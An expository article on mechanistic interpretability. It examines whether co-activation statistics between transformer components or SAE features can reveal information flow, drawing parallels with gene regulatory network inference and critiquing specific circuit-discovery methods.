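# Inferring information flow between model components from co-activation statistics

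## Neural network components, gene networks and the problem they share

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour and how those parts affect one another. Researchers often represent the network as a graph whose nodes are components, or parts of the network treated as single units. An edge from one component to another represents the first's influence on the second. Testing an edge directly requires altering the network and running it again, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Some methods therefore skip the direct test and draw an edge between two components that show co-activation, meaning that both are active on the same inputs more often, or more strongly, than they would be if they were independent. Biologists took the same shortcut with genes about two decades earlier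 and have since learned much about where it fails.

### A transformer at work on one sentence

The prompt "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", from O'Neill and Bui's *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), naturally continues with "Sam". In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence names two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, does this. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task is still used as a test case because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because the experimenter can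 vary names, places and phrasing at will (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026).

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each of its 12 layers then adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and there is one for every token position. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, slightly simplified, the stream after layer i is

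rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the layer's attention heads, mᵢ is the output of its MLP, and r₀ is the token's initial vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Since layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

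An attention head moves information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The output of a head at position t is

h(t) = Σᵤ A(t,u) · O V x(u)

where x(u) is the stream at position u. The matrices V and O are weights that training has fixed, and they determine what the head picks up and how it writes the result. The attention weights A(t,u) determine where it picks things up from. The head computes them afresh for every input, by comparing a "query" vector at position t with a "key" vector at position u, and in models of this type u never comes after t. A head "attends" to a position when its attention weight there is large.

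An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It reads the stream, computes the activations of a large set of neurons, passes each through a nonlinear function and adds a weighted sum of the results back to the stream. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The MLPs' contribution to IOI is less clear than that of the attention heads. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLP layers one at a time, only removing the first seriously hurt performance, but when they removed all except the first together, the model could no longer do the task. They did not investigate this further, and their account covers only attention heads.

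That account is a circuit: a subgraph of components and edges said to carry out a particular behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to a research programme of 2020 that described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. The algorithm here is short. Find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, output the one that is left. Three main groups of heads carry it out:

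1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "Elon". They attend back to the first "Elon" and write into the stream that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "Elon", pick up that signal, and write something that changes the queries of the next group.
3. Name-mover heads also act at "to". They copy whichever name they attend to into the output, and the altered query steers them away from "Elon", which leaves "Sam".

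The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One of the other four groups consists of eight backup name movers, which copy the right name mainly when the ordinary name movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues discovered this group by accident when they disabled all the ordinary name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%.

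Heads and MLP layers are coarse units. Individual neurons are finer, but many of them respond to unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite one neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons, and spreads each one over several neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation vector z from the model and computes a much longer vector f = ReLU(Ez + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. From f it then rebuilds an approximation ẑ = Df + c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

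‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in f so that only a few entries are above zero for any one token. Each entry of f is an SAE feature, and the matching column of D is its direction in the model's activation space. Some features are easy to interpret, such as one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to flattery like "a generous and gracious man".

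### Genes and the wiring between them

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a product, usually a protein. To express a gene, the cell copies it into messenger RNA (mRNA) and then builds the protein from the copy. The amount of mRNA serves as the gene's expression level. Cells in one body carry nearly the same genes but differ in which ones they express. Much of this difference is controlled by transcription factors, which are proteins that bind to DNA near a gene and raise or lower its expression. Transcription factors are also products of genes, and some of them regulate other transcription factors. *Machine learning methods for gene regulatory network inference* (Hegde, Nguyen and Cheng, 2025) defines a gene regulatory network as a graph in which each node is a gene and each directed edge is a regulatory interaction, which may activate or repress.

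In the late 1980s and the 1990s, biologists looked for such edges one binding site at a time, using laboratory techniques that show where a protein sits on a piece of DNA. In the early 2000s, microarrays let them measure the expression of thousands of genes in a single experiment, and RNA sequencing later did so more precisely, eventually in single cells. The cost of experiments that establish regulation did not fall as fast as the cost of measuring expression. *IAGRN*, which presents a recent inference method, still describes binding and perturbation assays as labour-intensive, costly and hard to extend to a whole genome. Biologists therefore tried to infer edges from expression data, because they had a lot of that data and very few known edges.

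Inferring regulation from expression data seemed plausible because, if a transcription factor activates a gene, samples with more of the factor should tend to have more of the gene's mRNA. Biologists also had a looser rule of thumb, "guilt by association", which says that genes with similar expression are more likely to belong to the same functional module. *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks* (Wolfe, Kohane and Butte, 2005) tested this rule across a large body of expression data. But two genes can serve the same function, and rise and fall together, without either regulating the other. Guilt by association therefore justifies grouping genes, but inferring which genes regulate which needs a further argument. Researchers later tested such inferences blind in a series of open competitions, the DREAM challenges.

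### Many nodes and hidden wiring

In both fields, researchers can easily record the activity of many nodes but have to infer which nodes affect which. Even GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers, and in each pair one head could in principle affect the other. The number is much larger for SAE features, since two layers with 10,000 features each allow 100 million edges between them.

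The simplest statistic for this purpose is correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation divides the covariance of the two quantities by the product of their standard deviations, so it ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Researchers usually compute it on observational data, which is activity recorded while the system runs undisturbed. O'Neill and Bui similarly count how often particular activity patterns in two heads occur together on the IOI task, and use the counts to judge whether information flows between the heads.

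The running example shows how correlation can suggest a false direct connection. For contrast, O'Neill and Bui use prompts in which a third person does the giving, such as "Andrej gave the model to", so no name repeats. The duplicate-token heads then have no repetition to signal, the S-inhibition heads have nothing to pass on, and nothing steers the name movers towards "Sam". Across a mix of prompts with and without a repeated name, we would expect all three groups to vary together, making every pair look connected. But in the circuit that Wang and colleagues drew, the duplicate-token heads influence the name movers through the S-inhibition heads. A direct edge from the duplicate-token heads to the name movers would therefore be an error, which the correlation alone could not reveal.

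The alternative is to intervene. Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with a fixed reference value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set outputs to zero, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output, so they used an average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name a head outputs but keeps the information that it outputs a name. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. For example, one could run the "Elon" prompt, insert a single head's output from the "Andrej" prompt, and measure how far the score for "Sam" falls.

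### Where models and cells differ

Lessons from gene networks carry over to language models only in part, because an interpretability researcher has several advantages that a biologist lacks.

- Anyone who holds the model can read its weights. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one, and the product shows how far the later layer reads what the earlier one writes. It does not show which connections matter on a given sentence, since attention depends on the input. Biologists have no such table. The nearest thing is data on where transcription factors bind, which, according to *Decoding cell fate*, researchers use to separate real regulation from spurious correlation and to give edges a direction.

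- The order of computation fixes the direction of every possible edge. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers in layers 9 and 10, so within one pass through the model influence can run only from the former to the latter. Two heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot affect each other at all. Gene networks contain feedback loops, and a correlation between two transcription factors leaves open which of them regulates the other, or whether both do.

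- A model's activity can be recorded exactly and in full, on as many inputs as the researcher cares to run. Expression data are noisy. Stock, Losert and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging prior knowledge to infer gene regulatory networks from single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, list among the troubles of single-cell measurements their sparsity and their "dropouts", cases where the method misses mRNA that is there. The mRNA is in any case only a stand-in for the regulation that biologists want to know about. Samples are scarce too. Linde, Schulze and colleagues (2015), in *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks*, put the usual ratio at thousands of genes to tens or hundreds of samples, which means that many different networks can fit the same data equally well.

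- In a model, a researcher can set any activation to any value, at any position, and put it back afterwards. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* counts this among the reasons why experiments on artificial networks are so much easier than experiments on brains, and the same goes for cells, where each perturbation is a piece of laboratory work. Easy does not mean easy to interpret, as the backup name movers show.

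A gene is a physical thing, so two laboratories that study the same gene can be confident that they mean the same node. SAE features, however, are the product of an analysis, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that they are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. An edge between two features in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in another SAE trained on the same model, even if the researchers using them did everything else right. The case for preferring SAE features to neurons has also weakened. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of plain MLP neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb.

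## What an edge between two components can mean

Researchers can agree on the nodes of a graph and still mean different things by its edges. An edge from an earlier component A to a later component B could mean that the weights let B read what A writes, that A affects B directly, that A affects B by any route, that the link between them matters for a particular task, or merely that the two tend to be active together. The same pair can meet some of these definitions but not others, so it matters which one a method measures.

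### Five definitions

An available connection exists if A writes to directions in the residual stream that B reads. The product of weights that Elhage and colleagues compute, which they call virtual weights, measures this:

C = W_in(B) · W_out(A)

Here W_out(A) is A's output weights and W_in(B) is B's input weights. An attention head has three input matrices, for its queries, keys and values, so each pair of heads has three such products. Any of them can be zero or close to it, because a head often works in only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, and one head can easily write to dimensions that the other doesn't read. Early circuit research on image models also took its edges from the weights. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) quotes a 2020 definition in which two nodes have an edge if they lie in adjacent layers, and the network's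 weights give the edge's strength.

A large weight does not show that the model uses the connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer in which the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a next-token prediction is the one to "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The paper attributes such weights to superposition, which forces many connections through few dimensions. Many of them have little effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 nats.

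The signal passed along a connection also varies from input to input, while the weight stays the same. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) separates the two for features of transcoders, which are SAE variants that predict an MLP's output from its input. One feature's contribution to another is a constant weight times the first feature's current activation, so an inactive feature contributes nothing, however large the weight.

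The direct effect is the change in B when only A's own contribution to B's input changes. Let s₀ be A's output on the original input and s₁ an altered output. Let Z stand for all the nodes between A and B, and Z(s₀) for the values they take when A's output is s₀. Averaged over inputs, the direct effect is

DE = E[ B(s₁, Z(s₀)) − B(s₀, Z(s₀)) ]

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this a natural direct effect, because the nodes in between keep the values they would have had anyway. Holding them at some other value gives a "controlled" direct effect, which may differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it has one if aspirin is held at any effective dose. A direct effect that is zero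 at some values of the other variables may therefore be nonzero at others, unless the system is linear.

Natural direct effects are hard to measure in people, because the experimenter would have to observe the same patients with and without the treatment. They are easier to measure in a language model, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention.

The total effect lets everything between A and B respond to the change:

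TE = E[ B(s₁, Z(s₁)) − B(s₀, Z(s₀)) ]

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses effects of this kind to rank pairs of attention heads. The method alters one head, lets the change spread to a second, and measures how the second head's altered activity affects the output. The paper notes that the resulting score includes effects that pass through other components, so it does not show that the two heads communicate directly.

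In a linear system, the total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that in transformers there is also a third term, an interaction between the two routes. For example, a neuron might output 1 if signals from A reach it both directly through the residual stream and through another component, and 0 otherwise. Each route alone then has an effect of 0, but both together have an effect of 1. Such interactions can arise throughout a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around every component as well as through it.

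An edge matters for a task if interfering with it changes how well the model does the task. Barez and colleagues give the score of an edge on input x as

S = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with A→B replaced))

where f is the model and M a measure of success, such as the gap between the logits for "Sam" and "Elon". "Replaced" means that B receives a reference value in place of A's actual output. Path patching, an extension of activation patching from components to edges, is the usual way to do this. A researcher then typically keeps the edges whose score exceeds some threshold. Whether an edge of this kind exists thus depends on the task, the reference value and the threshold, as well as on the model. A strong direct effect on B can even score zero, if no later component uses the change or if others make up for it as the backup name movers do.

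Statistical association requires no intervention. For graded activity the usual measure is Pearson's correlation,

r = Cov(A, B) / (σ_A σ_B)

and for components that are either on or off, one can compare how often both are on with what independence predicts:

L = P(A and B on) / ( P(A on) · P(B on) )

A ratio above 1 indicates co-activation. Swapping A and B doesn't change the result of either formula, so neither contains information about direction.

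The name a paper gives its edges is a poor guide to which definition applies. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) proposes a "direct-influence" edge from u to v. The method starts from a corrupted prompt, restores u to its value on the clean prompt, and then restores v as well. The edge's weight is the extra gain in the task score from restoring v. According to the paper, a large positive weight means that v mediates part of u's effect, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. If v depended on u alone, restoring u would already have restored v, and the weight would be zero. If u had no influence on v and their gains added up, the weight would equal the full gain from restoring v alone.

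### A chain of three components

A small linear example shows how far the definitions can diverge. Components a, b and c each have mean 0 and variance 1, and

b = 0.8a + u
c = 0.5b + v

The terms u and v come from parts of the input that are unrelated to a and to each other. So a feeds b, b feeds c, and a has no direct link to c. The duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads of the IOI circuit form a similar chain.

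Since the equation for c does not contain a, changing a while holding b constant leaves c where it was. The direct effect is 0. If b may respond, raising a by 1 raises b by 0.8, which raises c by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the total effect. For the correlation, put the first equation into the second:

c = 0.4a + 0.5u + v

Because a is unrelated to u and v, the covariance of a and c is 0.4 times the variance of a, or 0.4. Both standard deviations are 1, so the correlation is also 0.4.

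| Meaning of the edge | Value for a → c | Edge from a to c? |
|---|---|---|
| Available connection | weight 0 | no |
| Direct effect | 0 | no |
| Total effect | 0.4 | yes |
| Matters for a task (success measured by c) | 0, as the link carries nothing | no |
| Statistical association | 0.4 | yes |

The task row is only about the link from a to c. The links from a to b and from b to c do matter for the same task, and a circuit with only those two links would be complete.

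The total effect and the correlation are equal here only because of the numbers in the example. If the researcher chooses more varied inputs, so that a has a variance of 4, while the weights, u, and v stay the same, the total effect is still 0.4 but the correlation rises to about 0.66. With the original numbers, the correlation between c and a is 0.4 in either direction, but setting c to a new value does not change a.

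By itself, the correlation between a and c does not rule out a different system, c = 0.4a + w, in which a feeds c directly and b plays no part. Measuring b as well would help, because statistics such as partial correlation can adjust for it.

### Direct relative to which nodes

If we leave b out of the graph, c equals 0.4a plus a term unrelated to a. The direct effect of a on c is then 0.4 instead of 0, even though the system is the same.

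Philosophers of causation define direct causes relative to a set of variables. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, discusses James Woodward's definition, on which x is a direct cause of z if some intervention on x changes z while interventions hold all the other variables in the set at some value. If a variable that lies between x and z is added to the set, x may stop being a direct cause of z.

In the IOI circuit, the meaning of an edge depends on which components are treated as nodes. When Wang and colleagues test for a direct effect between two heads, they freeze all other heads at their original activations but let the MLP layers recompute, so "direct" means "not through another attention head". An S-inhibition head in layer 7 and a name mover in layer 9 are separated by two MLP layers, and the edge between the heads may run partly through those layers. If the MLP layers were also nodes, some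 or all of the edge's strength might belong to a longer path through them.

When the nodes are features, an attention head can be part of an edge instead of a node. Ge and colleagues traced a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets, and found that an earlier feature for the opening bracket supplied most of the input that activated it. Their graph connects the two features directly, but on average 83.8% of that contribution travelled through a single attention head in layer 1, which would be a node in a graph of heads. *Circuit Tracing*, from the same research thread as Elhage and colleagues' framework, draws its graphs for a replacement model in which a transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. An edge that is direct in that model may not be direct in the original.

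Missing nodes can hide a direct edge as well as create one. In an example of Eberhardt's, x influences z directly, but only in combination with two unobserved variables. When the other variables have suitable values, x = 1 lowers the probability that z = 1 from 0.8 to 0.65 if the second hidden variable is on, and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 if that variable is off. The second hidden variable is on 40% of the time, so the average probability when x = 1 is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9, which is exactly 0.8. x therefore appears to have no direct effect on z, and no experiment that sets only the observed variables can reveal the edge. Exact cancellation requires finely tuned probabilities, so it should be rare. Partial cancellation is more likely, and it would make a real edge look weak.

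SAE graphs can contain both kinds of error, because an SAE never reconstructs a model's activity perfectly. Ge and colleagues represent the reconstruction errors as separate nodes, but they do not trace the inputs to those nodes, and they remove the nodes before looking for a circuit. The resulting circuit therefore omits any influence that passes through them.

### The argument from co-activation to an edge

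With these definitions in place, the reasoning behind a co-activation edge can be set out as an argument:

1. A and B are active together more than chance would predict.
2. Nothing except an influence between A and B explains this.
3. The model computes A before B, so any influence runs from A to B.

Therefore A feeds B.

"Feeds" can mean a direct effect or a total effect. Either way, the second premise must exclude common input, a third source that drives both components. If the researcher means a direct effect, the premise must also exclude routes through other components. In the chain above, the argument from a to c therefore works only for a total effect.

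Whether two components co-activate beyond chance depends on a baseline. Two features that are each active on 90% of tokens will both be active on 81% of tokens even if they are independent, so a raw count of joint activity shows little. The baseline also depends on the inputs, as the jump from 0.4 to 0.66 illustrates. The choice of statistic, threshold and prompts can therefore affect whether the first premise holds.

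Most of the difficulty is in the second premise, that nothing else explains the co-activation. The main alternative explanations are common input and indirect effects. Conditional statistics try to remove these using observational data, and interventions test for them by changing A and watching B. The premise is especially hard to defend in language models because every component computes its activity from the same text. The example assumed that u and v came from unrelated parts of the input, which isn't guaranteed in a real model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related problem in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses regression to predict each component's activity from that of earlier ones, and draws edges where the regression assigns a weight. The usual statistical theory treats whatever such a regression leaves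 unexplained as independent noise. A model's activations are deterministic, so Yin and colleagues interpret the remainder as the error of fitting a linear formula to a nonlinear system. They therefore aim for a "dependency skeleton" rather than the causal effect of each edge, but they also describe the skeleton as showing which components influence which others, which requires the second premise.

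Computation order is the most secure part of the argument. CircuitLasso enforces it by fixing at zero every coefficient that would run from a later component to an earlier one. But the order holds only within a single forward pass. When a model generates a longer text, a late component can affect the next token, which early components then process on the following pass. Even within one pass, the order gives the direction of a possible influence but doesn't show that the influence exists. If two components merely share an input, applying the order to them produces an arrow that wrongly suggests the earlier one affects the later one.

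We can also check the conclusion directly. If the weights from A to B multiply to zero and the graph omits nothing between them, A cannot affect B directly, however strongly the two correlate. If we have a gold standard, which is a list of edges accepted as true, we can apply the whole argument to many pairs and count how often its conclusion is correct, as the DREAM challenges did for gene networks.

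### Binding and regulation in yeast

Biologists also use "edge" in more than one sense. An edge from a transcription factor to a gene may mean that the factor binds to DNA near the gene, or that the gene's expression changes when an experimenter removes the factor or increases its amount. Binding resembles an available connection because it puts the factor in a position to act. A change in expression after a knockout (deletion of the factor's gene) is a total effect, which may include effects through other genes.

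The two kinds of edge rarely match. *Characterizing regulatory path motifs in integrated networks using perturbational data* compared four networks for the same 23 yeast transcription factors: one from binding experiments, one from predicted binding sites, one from deletions and one from overexpression, in which cells make extra amounts of the factor. Any two networks overlapped more than expected by chance, but no factor-gene pair appeared in all four. The deletion and overexpression networks shared only about 2% of their edges with the two binding networks. An inference method could therefore score well against one of these networks and badly against another with the same output.

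Newer and more complete data confirm the mismatch. Fred Hutch's *Rewriting the story about the molecules that turn genes on and off* (2025) describes how Lakshmi Mahendrawada and colleagues mapped both the binding sites and the target genes of 126 transcription factors, nearly the full set in budding yeast. Binding near a gene predicted regulation poorly. Some factors bound near genes they did not regulate, and some regulated genes that had no detectable binding nearby. Indirect effects could explain some of the regulation without nearby binding, but they may not explain all of it. The scientific paper, *Low overlap of transcription factor DNA binding and regulatory targets* (2025), reports many distant targets even after rapid depletion of a factor, which leaves less time for effects to spread through other genes.

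Mateusiak, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Ubiquitous Functional Synergy Partially Explains Why Most Transcription Factor Binding Is Non-Functional*, tested whether measurement error could explain why so much binding appeared to have no effect. They used a different technique, in which the factor carries a protein fragment that attracts a mobile piece of DNA, and the DNA's insertion sites show where the factor has been. The new data agreed better with the perturbation experiments than the older data did, but most binding still had no measurable consequence. Among factors whose bound and responding genes overlapped significantly, the median share of bound genes that responded to overexpression was 20%. For the 25 genes that each factor bound most strongly, the median was 32%.

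Part of the explanation seems to be that a factor's effect depends on which other factors bind near the same gene. Mateusiak and colleagues found such dependences for 44 of the 97 factors they modelled. For instance, at genes where Gal4 binds weakly or not at all, the strength of Pdr3's binding is almost unrelated to how the gene responds to a change in Pdr3. They conclude that a network of simple links between factors and genes is not expressive enough, and that it should let some factors modify the effects of others.

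## Methods that infer edges from co-activation

The argument for a co-activation edge rests on two components being active together more than chance would predict. Researchers measure this in several ways, and these measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

### Measures of association

Suppose a model processes 1,000 tokens while a researcher records when four features are active. Feature A is active on 50 tokens, B on 40, and both on 20. C and D are each active on 500 tokens, and both are active on 400.

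The simplest measure is the co-occurrence count, which is 20 for A and B and 400 for C and D. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for how common the features are. It is the logarithm of L, the ratio from the previous section that compares joint activity with what independence predicts:

PMI(A, B) = log₂ L

PMI is 0 for independent components and rises by 1 each time the ratio of observed to expected joint activations doubles. If A and B were independent, we would expect 2 joint activations, so the observed 20 give a PMI of log₂ 10, or about 3.3. For C and D we would expect 250, so the observed 400 give a PMI of only about 0.7.

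For components that are either on or off, Pearson's correlation becomes

r = [ P(A and B on) − P(A on) · P(B on) ] / √[ P(A on) · P(A off) · P(B on) · P(B off) ]

Another common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is.

| Measure | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence count | 20 | 400 |
| PMI | 3.3 | 0.7 |
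| Pearson's correlation | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.29 | 0.67 |

PMI ranks A and B first, and the other three rank C and D first. PMI is high when features are active together much more often than chance would predict, which favours rare features. Two features that are each active on 100 of 500,000 tokens, and overlap on only one, have a PMI of 5.6.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applies PMI to SAE features of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene expression in single cells. Kendiukhov searched 500,000 positions for pairs of features, five or six layers apart, with a PMI above 3. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of features had at least one such partner. Kendiukhov calls these features "information highways", but each had more than 4,500 possible partners, so it is easy to find one with a PMI above 3. Kendiukhov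 is more cautious about co-activation within a layer, where a clustering algorithm sorted nearly all features into 6 to 12 modules. With so few modules, it may be almost unavoidable that two features share one, and they may co-activate because of shared statistical properties rather than shared biology.

An attention head outputs a vector, so there is no single number to correlate. Canonical correlation looks for the weighted sum of one head's outputs and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly:

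ρ = max over w and v of Corr( w·X, v·Y )

Suppose one head outputs X = (p, q) and another outputs Y = (q, s), where p, q and s are unrelated. Entries in the same position have a correlation of 0, but the canonical correlation is 1 because the weights w and v can select q from both outputs. If both outputs are single numbers, the canonical correlation is the absolute value of their Pearson correlation.

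In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a version of this measure to build graphs of attention heads. They recorded each head's query vectors while a model answered 400 reasoning questions, combined several canonical correlations into one score per pair of heads, and drew undirected edges between the heads in the top 25% of pairs. This rule gives a quarter of the pairs an edge even if every head is independent. Canonical correlation also needs many samples, because it searches all possible weightings for the best match and can find strong correlations between unrelated vectors when there are few samples relative to the dimensions.

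### The case for co-activation methods

O'Neill and Bui proposed their method as an alternative to automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), which removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the model's output. ACDC takes several hours to analyse the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Their method usually takes less than 15 seconds, and less than a minute on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

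They also count it as an advantage that the method needs no output metric, because the result of an ablation can depend heavily on the metric and on the reference value. Their paper illustrates this with a comparison of ROC AUC scores. The ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen head from the accepted circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen head outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one task, subnetwork probing, which learns which components a model can do without, scored 0.941 when it replaced activations with values from other prompts and 0.398 when it replaced them with zeros. A co-activation method avoids the problem by running the model normally, with no task-specific intervention.

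Other papers focus on the size and readability of the graphs. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) wanted a graph of all the SAE features in GPT-2 small, not just those active on one prompt. They used correlations because these took little compute, even for about 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that graphs built by tracing a model's computation can contain hundreds of densely connected nodes, which people then have to group by hand. Co-activation can form the groups automatically from a handful of prompts.

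O'Neill and Bui's method is faster and doesn't need a metric, but it still requires a similar choice. The researcher must choose negative prompts, on which the model does not use the circuit, and this choice partly determines which heads the method identifies. On one task they tried five kinds of negative prompts, and accuracy dropped considerably when the negatives were unrelated sentences. The method also cannot detect a head that behaves the same way on positive and negative prompts, even if the task depends on that head.

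### How O'Neill and Bui score pairs of heads

The method dates from 2024 and has seven steps:

1. Write 250 positive prompts, such as "Elon gave the model to", and 250 negative ones, such as "Andrej gave the model to". Run the model on them and average each head's output over all token positions.
2. Train a single SAE on the head outputs from just 10 of the prompts. It has 200 features for vectors of 768 numbers, so it compresses the outputs, whereas most SAEs expand them.
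3. For each head on each prompt, keep only the number of the most active feature. This integer is the head's code.
4. For every pair of heads, count how often each combination of codes occurs on the positive prompts and, separately, on the negative ones.
5. Add up the counts of the combinations that occur on positive prompts but never on negative ones. The total is the pair's score.
6. Rank the pairs by score and keep the top half. (For the results with fixed settings below, the paper gives a quarter instead, but reports that the exact share makes little difference.)
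7. Count how often each head appears in the remaining pairs, rescale the counts so that they sum to 1, and put every head above a threshold in the circuit.

In symbols, the score of heads g and h is

U(g, h) = Σ C⁺(c, d), over all code pairs (c, d) with C⁻(c, d) = 0

where C⁺ and C⁻ are the counts on positive and negative prompts.

Two heads can get a high score without being related. Suppose g has code 7 on every positive prompt and code 5 on every negative one, while h always has code 2. The combination (7, 2) then occurs on every positive prompt and on no negative one, so the pair gets the highest possible score. But because h never changes, the PMI between code 7 in g and code 2 in h is 0. In the same way, any head with codes that occur only on positive prompts will have higher scores with all the other heads. The method therefore skips the comparison with chance that the argument's first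 premise depends on.

O'Neill and Bui also tested a simpler version that ignores pairs and counts the codes each head uses only on positive prompts. They call this "node-level" identification and the version with pairs "edge-level". The table gives ROC AUCs for three tasks. "Fixed" means the same settings were used for every task, and the ACDC column shows the better result from two kinds of ablation.

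| Task | Node-level, fixed | Edge-level, fixed | Edge-level, tuned | ACDC, edge-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.863 | 0.589 |
| Greater-than | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.963 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

In the greater-than task, the model must continue "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" with a number above 24. In the docstring task, it must supply the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. On this task, ACDC beat the fixed version by 0.972 to 0.914. The tuned version narrowly beat ACDC, but the tuning searched for the settings that best reproduced the accepted circuit, which is impossible when the circuit is unknown.

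With fixed settings, the two versions differed by no more than about one standard deviation on any task, so comparing heads in pairs added little to looking at them one at a time. An even simpler method did nearly as well in some conditions. It ranks heads by how much their average output differs between positive and negative prompts, without using an SAE or pairs. With about 500 examples it scored roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, but on docstring it got worse as examples were added.

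Two further experiments in the paper's appendices help explain what the method detects. One used small transformers whose weights a compiler had written to perform known algorithms, such as reversing a list. These models do only one task, so no negative prompt could switch the circuit off. O'Neill and Bui instead created the negative examples by zeroing the activations of the relevant heads and adding noise to the others. The method scored a perfect 1.0, but it only had to identify which heads they had zeroed, and they acknowledge that the task was relatively simple.

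The other experiment replaced the pair score with the entropy of the code combinations, a measure of how varied they are. On IOI the ROC AUC never exceeded 0.50. A likely reason is that joint entropy measures variety and not dependence:

H(g, h) = H(g) + H(h) − I(g; h)

I(g; h) is the mutual information between the heads, which is the average PMI over all combinations of their codes. If each head's entropy is fixed, stronger dependence between the heads lowers their joint entropy.

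### An edge-level method that outputs heads

The last step of the procedure discards the pairs and keeps only a yes or no for each head. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge this and use it to justify the comparison with ACDC, since both outputs can be reduced to a list of heads. The ROC AUCs in the table, including those labelled "edge-level", therefore measure how well a method finds heads.

The arrows in their circuit diagrams come from a drawing rule that joins every head in one layer to every head in the next. The rule leaves out connections that skip a layer, such as one from an S-inhibition head in layer 7 to a name mover in layer 9. It also adds arrows for which the method has no evidence. Averaging over token positions also loses the information that the duplicate-token heads act at the second "Elon" and the S-inhibition heads at "to".

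The ranked pairs would not make a usable list of edges either. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so the top half contains 5,148, while the 26 heads in the accepted IOI circuit form only 325 pairs. A figure in the paper compares the pair scores with the accepted circuit, but it marks a pair as fully correct whenever both heads are in the circuit, whether or not they are connected.

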